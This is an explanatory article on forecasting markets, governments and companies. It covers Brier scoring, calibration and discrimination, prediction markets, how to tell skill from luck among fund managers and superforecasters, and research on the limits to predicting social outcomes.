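# Predicting markets, governments and companies: the limits of forecasting social systems and the advantage it can give

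## What it means to predict a social outcome, and how predictions are scored

Social forecasting is the attempt to predict what people and institutions will do. Central banks forecast inflation, intelligence services forecast coups, investors forecast profits and bookmakers forecast elections. The field draws on economics, political science, psychology and statistics. Its main tools for measuring accuracy come from meteorology, where forecasters have long had to compare each day's prediction with the next day's weather.

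Forecasters face different problems with markets, governments and companies. A market price is public and already reflects what many people expect, so someone who forecasts a jump in the oil price by March is in effect disagreeing with the people who now trade oil for March delivery. A few people usually decide whether a government invades a neighbour or raises a tariff, and they may not have made up their minds yet or may hide their decision once they have. A company's fate can take years to settle and depends on customers, rivals, lenders and employees, most of whom never meet. Forecasters also get different amounts of practice. Someone who forecasts daily prices in a single market sees a couple of hundred outcomes a year, while someone who forecasts wars may see a handful in a career.

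### Prediction, explanation and control

Being able to explain the last crisis is weak evidence that someone could predict the next one. A historian may correctly trace a bank's failure to reckless lending, yet a forecaster who knew all about the lending a year earlier might have had no way to tell which of a dozen equally reckless banks would fail. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) distinguishes two things people call "understanding": the feeling of having made sense of something, and success in accounting for what actually happens. Neither implies the other, since people can afterwards make sense of an event that nobody could have predicted, and a model can predict well even if nobody can interpret it.

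A popular way to predict how far a Twitter post will spread is to watch it for a while and then estimate its final reach. This gives much better results than forecasting from information available beforehand, but it answers a different question: which posts that have begun to spread will keep spreading. The same mistake is easy to make with companies, since picking winners among firms with two years of rising sales is much easier than picking them on the day they were founded. A forecast therefore needs a date and a record of what the forecaster knew on that date. *ForecastBench* (2024), a public test of AI forecasting systems, addresses this by accepting only questions that are still open when the forecasts are submitted.

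Hofman and colleagues also showed that defensible choices about which data to include and how to score predictions can make the same model look extremely accurate or much less accurate. They used one month of Twitter posts that linked to 100 popular websites, and a simple model that predicted a post's reach from the past performance of the person who started it. A researcher who kept only part of the data and measured how reliably the model ranked successful posts above unsuccessful ones could have called the predictions extremely accurate. Another who used all the data and measured how much of the variation in reach the model accounted for would have reported that 60% remained unexplained.

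A record of correct predictions is evidence of foresight only to the extent that the forecaster did not influence the outcomes. A finance minister who says in January that fuel duty will rise in April, and then raises it, has shown control over fuel duty, not foresight. Many cases involve both foresight and influence. For example, an investor who forecasts a company's collapse may be selling its shares at the same time.

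### Chances and base rates

"Tension between the two countries will grow" is useless as a forecast, because hardly any outcome would refute it. A probability forecast is a stated chance, from 0 to 1, that a precisely defined event will happen by a set date. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give an example from a four-year tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored: would there be a substantial military conflict between China and North Korea during 2014? Competitors supplied a probability every day until a conflict broke out or the year ended. (Whoever writes such a question must also say what counts as substantial.)

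A single outcome almost never proves a forecast stated as a probability wrong. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the forecast may still have been sound, because it allowed a 30% chance of that result. Forecasters therefore have to be judged over many forecasts, on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher chances to events that happen than to events that do not.

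A forecaster can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. The base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and Merkle and Hartman describe a "base rate judge" who reports that number every time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that 38.1% of the settled yes-or-no questions on Kalshi, a US exchange for contracts on future events, came out "yes". The figure was 40.2% for politics and 24.0% for weather. Someone who gave every political question a 40% chance of "yes" would have had nearly perfect calibration without being able to tell one question from another. People often do worse than this. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) found in 41.6 million trades that traders bet too heavily on "yes" in markets that mostly settle "no", which looks like neglect of the base rate.

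Deciding what "a given kind" means is difficult. An airline that has missed a bond payment belongs to the classes of airlines, companies, and companies that have missed bond payments, and each class has its own bankruptcy rate. Tournament questions make the problem worse because they range from share indices to disease counts, and a single base rate for such a mixture means little.

### The Brier score by hand

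The usual measure for a set of probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. For each question, take the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap between them, then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Brier scores for yes-or-no questions range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who assigns every event a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives the same baseline.

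Suppose two people forecast the answers to five invented yes-or-no questions. Omar knows only that the answer to such questions is yes about 40% of the time, so he gives each one a probability of 0.4. Ruth studies each case.

| Question | Outcome | Omar's forecast | Squared gap | Ruth's forecast | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut its rate at its next meeting? | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
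| Will the share index end the quarter higher? | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Will parliament pass the budget by the deadline? | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Will the regulator block the merger by June? | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Will the airline file for bankruptcy this year? | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **Total** | | | **1.20** | | **0.74** |

Omar's score is 1.20/5 = 0.24 and Ruth's is 0.74/5 = 0.148. Ruth's is better, although the budget alone accounts for two thirds of her total. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If she had been certain that the budget would pass and put 1.0, her total would have been 1.25 and her score 0.25, slightly worse than Omar's, even though he knew nothing about any of the five.

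Could Ruth improve her score by shading her answers? Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, designed the measure to remove that temptation, after long complaints that weather forecasters were "playing the system". If Ruth believes that the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

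The last term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so she gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. The remaining term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from uncertainty about the outcome. If nobody could know more than that the probability is 0.7, no forecaster can expect to score below 0.21 on that question.

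Brier illustrated the score with ten actual rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Dividing his scores by two makes them comparable with Ruth's and Omar's. The IARPA tournament also used the 0-to-2 scale.

Calibration and discrimination both sit inside the score. Merkle and Hartman set out the split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

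Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of a judge who gives every question the base rate. Suppose 40 of 100 questions come true, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Ruth gives 0.7 to fifty of them, and 35 of those happen; she gives 0.1 to the other fifty, and 5 happen. Her miscalibration is zero because these frequencies match her probabilities. Her discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's frequency (0.7 and 0.1) and the base rate of 0.4, which is 0.09, so her score is 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. If she had sorted the questions the same way but given 0.9 to the likelier group, miscalibration would have added 0.02, for a score of 0.17. Anyone with her past record could correct that overconfidence by arithmetic, but no such correction would help Omar, who has not sorted the questions at all.

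### Better than whom?

A forecaster can get a good Brier score without knowing anything useful if the questions are easy. Suppose someone is asked five questions such as whether a particular stable country will leave the United Nations this month. If they answer 0.05 each time and none of the events happens, their Brier score is 0.0025, about one-sixtieth of Ruth's 0.148. Hit rates have the same defect. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will come up tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive.

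A forecaster can be right most of the time about rare events, such as coups, wars and sovereign defaults, by always predicting that they will not happen. The same is true of tornadoes. In 1884 Lieutenant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 forecasts, 100 of which predicted tornadoes, and claimed that between 95.6% and 98.6% of his forecasts were accurate. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had always forecast "no tornadoes".

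The simplest way to compare forecasters fairly is to have them answer the same questions at the same time. If they answered different questions, the scorer can try to adjust for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one method, which takes the Brier score on each question, subtracts an estimate of that question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. The adjusted score can be no more reliable than the difficulty estimates. The organisers of *ForecastBench* ranked systems by this adjusted score until March 2026, when they switched to an index, 100 × (1 − √score), on which higher is better. Without the difficulty adjustment, Ruth's score of 0.148 becomes 61.5 on that index and Omar's 0.24 becomes 51.0.

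A forecaster's edge is how much more accurate they are than a stated rival, and a claim of edge is hard to evaluate if no rival is stated. The meaning of a good result also depends on the rival. Beating the base rate shows that a forecaster can tell more likely cases from less likely ones. The average of a crowd is usually harder to beat, because individual errors partly cancel. On a specialised subject, the natural comparison is an expert or a superforecaster, one of the small group with the best records in the Good Judgment tournaments. To beat a market price, a forecaster needs information or judgement that people with money at stake have not yet acted on.

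Hofman and colleagues also ask for a comparison with the best score anyone could achieve. Some behaviour is very regular. In a study of 50,000 mobile phone users, people were at their most-visited location 70% of the time in any given hour, so guessing that someone is in their usual place works well. Other outcomes are more like a die roll, and for those a mediocre score may be close to the best possible. For most social systems nobody knows what the best possible score is, so it is difficult to tell whether a poor record is due to poor forecasters.

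### Prediction markets

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A "yes" contract priced at 40 cents is meant to represent a 40% chance, as Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) explains. Anyone who puts the chance at 50% expects to gain ten cents on each contract at that price and has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up, while anyone who puts it at 30% has a reason to sell. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) showed in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that if traders have a particular, moderate aversion to risk, each one's stake grows in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price, and the price settles exactly at the average belief, weighted by wealth. Under other plausible attitudes to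 risk, the price typically differs from that average by a percentage point or less when beliefs are moderately spread out, and by more near 0 and 1. They were responding to the economist Charles Manski, who had shown that if traders care nothing about risk and bet everything they have, one can infer from a price of 33 cents only that a third of them think the chance is above 33%.

The average belief can be wrong, and the evidence on its accuracy is mixed. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached, but that cheap contracts won too rarely to repay their buyers. Le found that prices of political contracts were too close to 50%. He estimated that a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before settlement had about an 83% chance of paying out. In *Prices,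 Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) found that sports prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but sharply miscalibrated near expiry. Some of these biases also depend on how researchers weight the contracts. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket, the other leading exchange, lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight but gained 4.1% when related contracts were first grouped by event. Market prices are hard for most forecasters to beat, but reading one as an exact probability requires some knowledge of the topic and the time left to run.

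Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $26 billion in May 2026 to $53 billion in July, according to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026). Sport accounted for most of the increase. Finance and economics together made up less than 1% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days to 20 November, according to Fortune figures cited in UA.News' *Institutional trading volumes on prediction market platform Kalshi rose 4,124%*. For prices and companies, the more serious rival is therefore usually the ordinary stock or bond market.

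People disagree about how much better than all these rivals a forecaster could become. Some think a much more capable mind would out-predict everyone else and so outmanoeuvre them. Others, including the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, think even such a mind could not predict social systems much better. Astral Codex Ten quotes the two as predicting that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events.

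## How to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one

Any claim that one forecaster is better than others rests on past results, but luck alone can produce an impressive record. Suppose 1,024 people toss coins to predict whether a share index will rise or fall over the next month, and they do this ten times. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one will have a perfect record. About eleven will get at least nine right. Their results don't reflect any skill, and each of them still has a 50% chance of being wrong next month.

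The odds against a person picked in advance getting all ten calls right by chance are more than 1,000 to 1. But once someone has searched the whole crowd for the best record, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of the 1,024 would be perfect, which is 63%. Success stories nearly always come from such a search. For example, Hindustan Times reports that one developer of AI forecasting systems turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. Judging how much luck that took would require knowing how many other people made similar bets and lost.

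### Regression to the mean

Most real forecasters have some skill, the part of their results that would persist on new questions, and some luck, the part that would not. The people at the top of a ranking have usually had more than their share of both. Next year they keep the skill, but their luck will on average be no better than anyone else's, so their results tend to fall back towards the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If skill and luck are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of a lead that a forecaster should expect to keep is

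expected share kept = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of luck)

Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how widely results spread. If skill and luck have equal variance, someone who finished ten points above average should expect to finish five points above average next time. Coin-tossers differ only in luck, so even the best of them should expect an average result next time.

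A simple test is to rank forecasters on their results in one period and see how they do in the next. It works badly when the first period is short, because luck then largely determines who ranks highest, and the few skilled forecasters are scattered through the ranking.

### How long a record has to be

Suppose an investor beats a benchmark, such as a share index, by 3% a year on average, but the yearly margin varies with a standard deviation of 6%. The ratio of the two is 0.5, which is respectable for a professional. To check whether luck could explain the result, statisticians divide the average margin by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is. The standard error equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years, *T*. The result is the t-statistic:

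*t* = (average margin / standard deviation) × √*T*

By convention, a t-statistic of about 2 is good evidence of skill, since over a long record luck alone would produce a value that high only about 2% of the time. Here 2 = 0.5 × √*T*, so the investor needs a 16-year record.

Even 16 years is optimistic. The investor's expected t-statistic is then 2, so there is about an even chance that the actual figure will be lower. It takes 36 years to have an 84% chance of exceeding 2. The threshold also has to be higher if the investor was picked from a large group. Among 1,024 investors with no skill, about 23 would exceed 2 by luck, and a threshold of about 3.1 is needed to reduce that number to one.

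| Average margin / standard deviation | Years to an expected t-statistic of 2 | Years to an expected t-statistic of 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 38 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 154 |

People who answer many separate questions can demonstrate skill faster. Someone who gets 60% of even-chance calls right beats chance by 0.1 per call, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes about 100 calls. At 55% it takes about 400, or roughly two years of daily price forecasts.

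The same arithmetic applies to Ruth's win over Omar in the previous section's five-question example. Her margin varied so much from question to question that its t-statistic is only 0.8. With the same average margin and variation, she would need about 30 questions to reach 2. The questions would also have to be unrelated, because twenty questions about one election may amount to little more than a single test.

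### Thousands of fund managers

Mutual funds are useful for studying skill because there are thousands of them and they report returns every month. Researchers usually measure a manager by alpha, the fund's average return minus what a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market would have earned. A fund's estimated alpha includes luck as well as its true alpha, which is what the manager could expect to achieve in the long run.

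Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, simulated the range of estimated alphas that would appear if managers differed only in luck. They used the returns of 3,156 actively managed US share funds from January 1984 to September 2006. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, which left an artificial fund as volatile as the real one but with a true alpha of zero. They then drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's t-statistic. They did this 10,000 times, each time using the same months for all the funds because funds that hold similar shares tend to be lucky or unlucky together.

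About 30% of the real funds had a positive estimated alpha after expenses. Those around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year while in the sample, enough to make their managers look highly skilled, but their t-statistic was only about 1.0. The artificial funds at the same percentile averaged 1.3, and about 90% of the simulations produced a higher figure than the real funds did. A true alpha of zero after expenses means that a manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs, so the real funds near the top did worse than expected if every manager had that much skill. The real funds matched the artificial ones only in the top 3% or so. Fama and French could not separate the good managers in that group from bad managers who had been very lucky, and they expected the group as a whole to do about as well in future as low-cost index funds, which track the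 market.

Before expenses, the results were more spread out than luck could easily explain. The real t-statistic was 2.04 at the 95th percentile, compared with a simulated average of 1.68, and −2.19 at the 5th percentile, compared with −1.71. Some managers therefore seem to be better than the benchmark and others worse. Fama and French matched the data best by assuming that true alphas have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. In that case, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25%, and about one in forty has one above 2.5%.

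The standard error of a single fund's estimated alpha averaged 3.4% a year, nearly three times the spread in skill. Putting both numbers into the formula for regression to the mean gives

1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²) ≈ 0.12

If a fund beat its benchmark by 5% a year before expenses, the best guess is that its true alpha is about 0.6% a year, which would not cover expenses of about 1%. This estimate is rough because it uses the average standard error of funds' measured alphas, 3.4% a year. A fund with a long, steady record has a smaller standard error, so its result should be discounted less.

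### Correcting for many tests

Another approach is to estimate how many of the apparent winners are lucky. A false discovery is a fund that passes a test of skill although its true alpha is zero, and the false discovery rate is the share of such funds among all those that pass. An example in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) can be restated for 1,000 funds. Suppose 750 have a true alpha of zero, 230 a negative alpha and 20 a positive one. The researcher sets a threshold that 5% of zero-alpha funds will exceed by luck. About 38 of the 750 will pass, along with 18 of the 20 skilled funds, so about two thirds of the apparent winners are false discoveries.

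A real researcher would have to estimate the number of zero-alpha funds, 750 in this example, from the test results. Each fund has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the fund's true alpha were zero. The p-values of zero-alpha funds spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of funds with large positive or negative alphas cluster near 0. So nearly all the funds with p-values above, say, 0.6 should be zero-alpha funds. About 300 funds in the example have p-values that high. The range from 0.6 to 1 covers 40% of the scale, so the estimated total is 300/0.4 = 750.

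Barras and colleagues applied the method to 2,076 US share funds that existed at some time between 1975 and 2006. They estimated that after costs 75.4% had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha, a share too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated share of skilled funds had been 14.4% in early 1990. Before expenses, the skilled share over the full period was 9.6%, which suggests that most funds with skilled managers kept the benefit in fees or wasted it. They also used the method to choose a portfolio of funds each year from 1980 to 2006, which had an alpha of 1.45% a year. This is some of the better evidence that a few managers had skill and that investors could have identified them in advance.

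### How much skill the tests miss

These studies are more reliable on how hard skill is to detect than on how many managers have it. A test's power is the chance that it detects skill that exists, and for fund returns it is often low. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) objected that the p-values of skilled funds cluster near 0 only if their alphas are large compared with the noise. A manager with a true alpha of 2% a year can easily have an unremarkable record and a p-value of 0.7, and the method then counts the fund as zero-alpha. In their simulations, it misclassified 65% of funds with alphas of plus or minus 2% and 90% of those with alphas of plus or minus 1%. Adding more funds did not help, because the error comes from the noise in each fund's record. Longer records reduced the error slowly, and even 200 years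 of returns might not be enough.

They also pointed out an inconsistency in the original results. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% must have positive alpha before expenses, but the same method finds that in only about 10%. The obvious explanation is that the method counts many funds as zero-alpha in both cases because their records are too noisy to classify.

In a reply also called *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020), Barras and colleagues found that reasonable changes to the simulation's assumptions made the bias much smaller, and that the method performed far better on data extended to 2018. Maryland Smith, the business school where Wermers teaches, says in a summary (2020) that both sides' results are reasons for care when samples are small. The estimate that only 0.6% of funds are skilled therefore deserves little confidence.

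The test that Fama and French used has a similar weakness. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) built artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled, and found that the test often failed to detect the skill. One reason is that Fama and French included funds with very short histories. When a simulation draws only a few months from such a fund, it can produce a huge t-statistic by chance, which makes real funds look ordinary by comparison. But even with complete histories, the test's power in one set of simulations was at most 22.4%. The best skilled fund had an average t-statistic of 2.94, compared with 2.65 for the luckiest unskilled fund. The highest estimated alpha was, on average, greater among the unskilled funds than among the skilled ones.

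Harvey and Liu found the opposite fault in a rival method, which Robert Kosowski and colleagues had used in 2006 to argue that a substantial number of managers were skilled. In some tests on artificial data with no skilled funds, the method reported skill about 40% of the time, although its intended error rate was 10%. When Harvey and Liu applied an improved version of the Fama–French test to real funds, their results fell between those of the two earlier studies. The safest reading is that some managers can beat the market before fees, but few leave much of the gain for their investors, and a decade of returns is rarely enough to identify them.

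### When a famous success is a bad sign

A forecaster who predicted something extraordinary, such as a crash that almost everyone else missed, still needs a long record to show skill. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that such a success can be evidence of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to the signals they receive make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme happens.

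In an invented example, five market crashes occur over 100 quarters. Ines and Victor watch the same warning sign. It appears in 20 quarters, four of which have a crash. The other 80 quarters have one crash. When the sign appears, Ines gives a crash a probability of 0.2, which is exactly right. Victor overreacts and says 0.9. Both say 0.01 when the sign is absent.

| | Quarters | Crashes | Ines's forecast | Victor's forecast |
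|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| No warning sign | 80 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Brier score over 100 quarters** | | | **0.042** | **0.140** |

Victor can truthfully claim to have predicted four of the five crashes. Ines never gave a crash more than a 20% chance, so a journalist looking for someone who predicted one would overlook her. But Victor also raised 16 false alarms. He had the same information as Ines but was overconfident, and his Brier score is more than three times as bad as hers. He would have done much better by ignoring the sign and giving every quarter the base rate of 5%, which scores 0.048.

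Denrell and Fang found a pattern consistent with this in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, they examined three years of experts' quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation for the Wall Street Journal. The experts who had scored a big win by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the longer term. Three years is a short record for judging any one forecaster, so the finding is better evidence about the group than about any individual in it.

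Bold forecasts are sometimes justified. If 18 of the 20 warning signs had led to a crash, Victor's 0.9 would have been exactly right and Ines would have been much too timid. We can tell whether a forecaster's boldness is justified by counting all of their extreme predictions, including the failed ones that everyone has forgotten.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best evidence that forecasting skill exists comes from the IARPA tournament, which kept such a count from 2011 to 2015. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* describes it as a contest between five university-led teams to get the best probability forecasts out of large crowds of volunteers. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), each team built its own platform, but all of them answered the same questions, with horizons from a few weeks to several months. One team was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists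 Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. IARPA stopped funding the others after the second year.

After the first year of the Good Judgment Project, the organisers took the top 2% of their forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams. Choosing people by their past results can select lucky ones, as happens when investors choose fund managers, but the organisers then tracked how the same people did on new questions. If the top 2% had only been lucky, they should have dropped to about average in the second year, and only about one in fifty of them should have made the top 2% again.

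Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on many topics. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) says that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, and that the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in successive years was about 0.65. With that correlation, a forecaster would on average keep about two thirds of a lead after regression to the mean, compared with the eighth or so implied by the fund figures. The comparison is loose, because a volunteer can stay ahead partly by working harder than other volunteers, while a fund manager competes with people who are all paid to try.

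The elite teams make the result harder to interpret, because gaining keen and able teammates could have offset the slight decline expected in the second year among people who had been lucky in the first. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the elite teams significantly outperformed all other groups, and their members were more likely to share relevant news and ask each other questions. Mellers and colleagues credited the superforecasters' performance to ability and thinking style, skills specific to forecasting, motivation, and the enriched environment, and concluded that they were "partly discovered and partly created". The tournament is strong evidence that accuracy persisted, but weaker evidence of how much would have persisted if the superforecasters had kept working alone.

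The project also trained ordinary forecasters and put some of them in teams. The training taught people to compare a question with similar past cases, look at historical trends, average different opinions, use mathematical models and watch for predictable biases. Tetlock and Gardner report that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole tournament year. Some of the skill that separates good forecasters from the rest can therefore be taught. They also report that in the first year ordinary teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.

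According to Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell events that would happen from events that would not as reliably as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. That fivefold gain in warning time would matter a great deal to a government or company that needs months to prepare. However, the comparison is with other volunteers, not with a market price, and it covers only how well each group separated the two kinds of event, not how well calibrated their forecasts were. The tournament's questions also usually ran for months at most, so the result gives little guidance about forecasts several years ahead.

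## Why social outcomes resist prediction even with good data

Even the best forecasters in the IARPA tournament made errors. Part of that error may have been reducible, meaning that someone with better data or a better model could have avoided it. Irreducible error is what would remain even if the forecaster knew everything that anyone could know on the day of the forecast, because the outcome also depended on things nobody could have known by then. The amount of irreducible error limits how much forecasters can improve.

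### Reducible and irreducible error

Suppose a model predicts the school grades of 100 students who look identical in the data, with the same family income, the same test scores and the same answers to every survey question. The model has to make the same prediction for all of them. Their actual grade averages have a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 0.50, and the model predicts 2.8. Its average squared error is

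0.50 + (3.0 − 2.8)² = 0.54

A better model working from the same data could remove only the 0.04. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, show that the expected error of any prediction splits in this way:

expected squared error = average variance among people who look identical in the data + average squared gap between the prediction and those people's true average

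They call the gap "learning error" and the variance "irreducible error". But better data can shrink the variance too. If a new survey question split the 100 students into two equal groups with averages of 3.4 and 2.6, the average variance within the groups would be 0.34, so the question would have removed 0.16 of the supposedly irreducible error. For this reason, Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling an outcome unpredictable. They separate the error that comes from poor models and poor measurement from "aleatoric" error, the randomness that no data or model could remove. They argue that nobody can know how large the aleatoric part is, because nobody knows what researchers will one day be able to measure. The size of the aleatoric part also depends on the exact question. Predicting how someone will vote at the next election is easier than predicting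 their vote three elections from now.

Yan and Rahal are right that a poor score alone can't show how predictable an outcome is. Researchers can get better evidence by running the same process many times from the same starting point. If the results differ, the differences can't be predicted from anything that was the same in every run.

### Skill and luck on Twitter

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, use a simple model of success:

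success = *f*(quality) + luck

Quality covers every stable attribute that helps a person, product or post to succeed, and luck is random variation unrelated to quality. Now imagine a forecaster who knows the quality of everything exactly, and also knows the function *f* that turns quality into expected success. The share of the variation that this ideal forecaster still cannot explain is

*F* = average variance in success among things of equal quality / total variance in success

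The share explained is *R*² = 1 − *F*. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average every time. In roulette *F* is 1, so even the ideal forecaster scores 0. In the first section's five-question example, Ruth's Brier score was 0.148 and the base rate's was 0.24, so her *R*² was 1 − 0.148/0.24, or about 0.38.

Martin and colleagues tested how close real predictions could get to the limit by trying to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link, using only information available before the link began to spread. They used 852 million posts by 51 million users from February 2015, fitting their models to the first three weeks and testing them on the last.

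| What the model knew | *R*² |
|---|---|
| The link's website, subject and time of posting | close to 0 |
| The same, plus how far the link had spread before | below 0.05 |
| The user's followers, activity and account age | about 0.2 |
| User information, including how far the user's earlier posts had spread | 0.42 |

For the 183 million posts with complete information, the best model explained 48% of the variation in reach. A model using only the reach of the user's earlier posts did almost as well as one using all the information. Martin and colleagues took this as a sign that much of the remaining variation was luck. That inference is fairly weak, because their models included a link's subject category and the words in its title, but not whether it was funny, shocking or first with the news. A model that included those qualities might have done better.

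They therefore also simulated the process on an artificial network of 7 million users, where they controlled how infectious each link was. They started links from 10,000 different users at 800 levels of infectiousness and ran each combination 1,000 times, for 8 billion runs in all. Differences between runs with the same user and the same infectiousness could only come from luck.

When all links were equally infectious, at a level that matched Twitter's average, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an *R*² of 0.93. Success then depended mostly on who posted the link. But the maximum fell to 0.60 when infectiousness varied between links by just 15% around a low average, even though the forecaster still knew every link's infectiousness exactly. This is probably because the more infectious links sometimes spread very far and sometimes barely spread at all. Small errors in estimating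 infectiousness also made predictions much less accurate. In one set of simulations, *R*² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error rose from 20% to 30%.

Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limit on prediction is close to what their Twitter models achieved. Their simulations show that a large share of the variation in outcomes can be unpredictable even when the rules are simple and the forecaster knows them all. The figure of 0.60 is less reliable as an estimate for Twitter itself, because the simulated network left out a lot, including people's tendency to follow others with similar interests.

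### Eight copies of one music market

Publishers and record companies have strong reasons to predict hits, but they are bad at it. Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. MCA Records spent $2.2 million on a first album by the singer Carly Hennessy, which sold 378 copies in its first three months. Fans of Harry Potter can reply that the publishers failed to see how good the book was. To settle the argument, someone would have to rerun history several times from the day the book came out and see how often it became a hit.

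Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar with songs in their Music Lab experiment, published in 2006. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) describes it and a follow-up. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other eight were separate "worlds", where people also saw how many times others in their world had downloaded each song. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 people in total and about 700 in each world. The songs were in no particular order the first time, but the second time the researchers listed each world's most downloaded songs first.

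Songs' shares of downloads differed more between the eight worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no download counts. Every world had the same songs, the same kind of visitors and the same starting point, so quality alone would have given each song about the same share in all eight. In the second run, the ballad "Life's Mystery" ranked in the bottom half in six worlds and in the top half in the other two. The average difference between worlds was about 50% larger in the second run than in the first, although the increase falls just short of statistical significance.

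The explanation is cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success. With the sorted list, people had almost a 50% chance of listening to the top song, compared with about 5% for a song in the middle. A song that happened to get a few early downloads therefore got many more listeners. This also made success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has an equal share and approaches 1 when a single song takes everything, was between 0.45 and 0.56 in the eight worlds of the second run, compared with 0.19 in the group that saw no counts. A huge hit is therefore weak evidence that the product was much better than its rivals.

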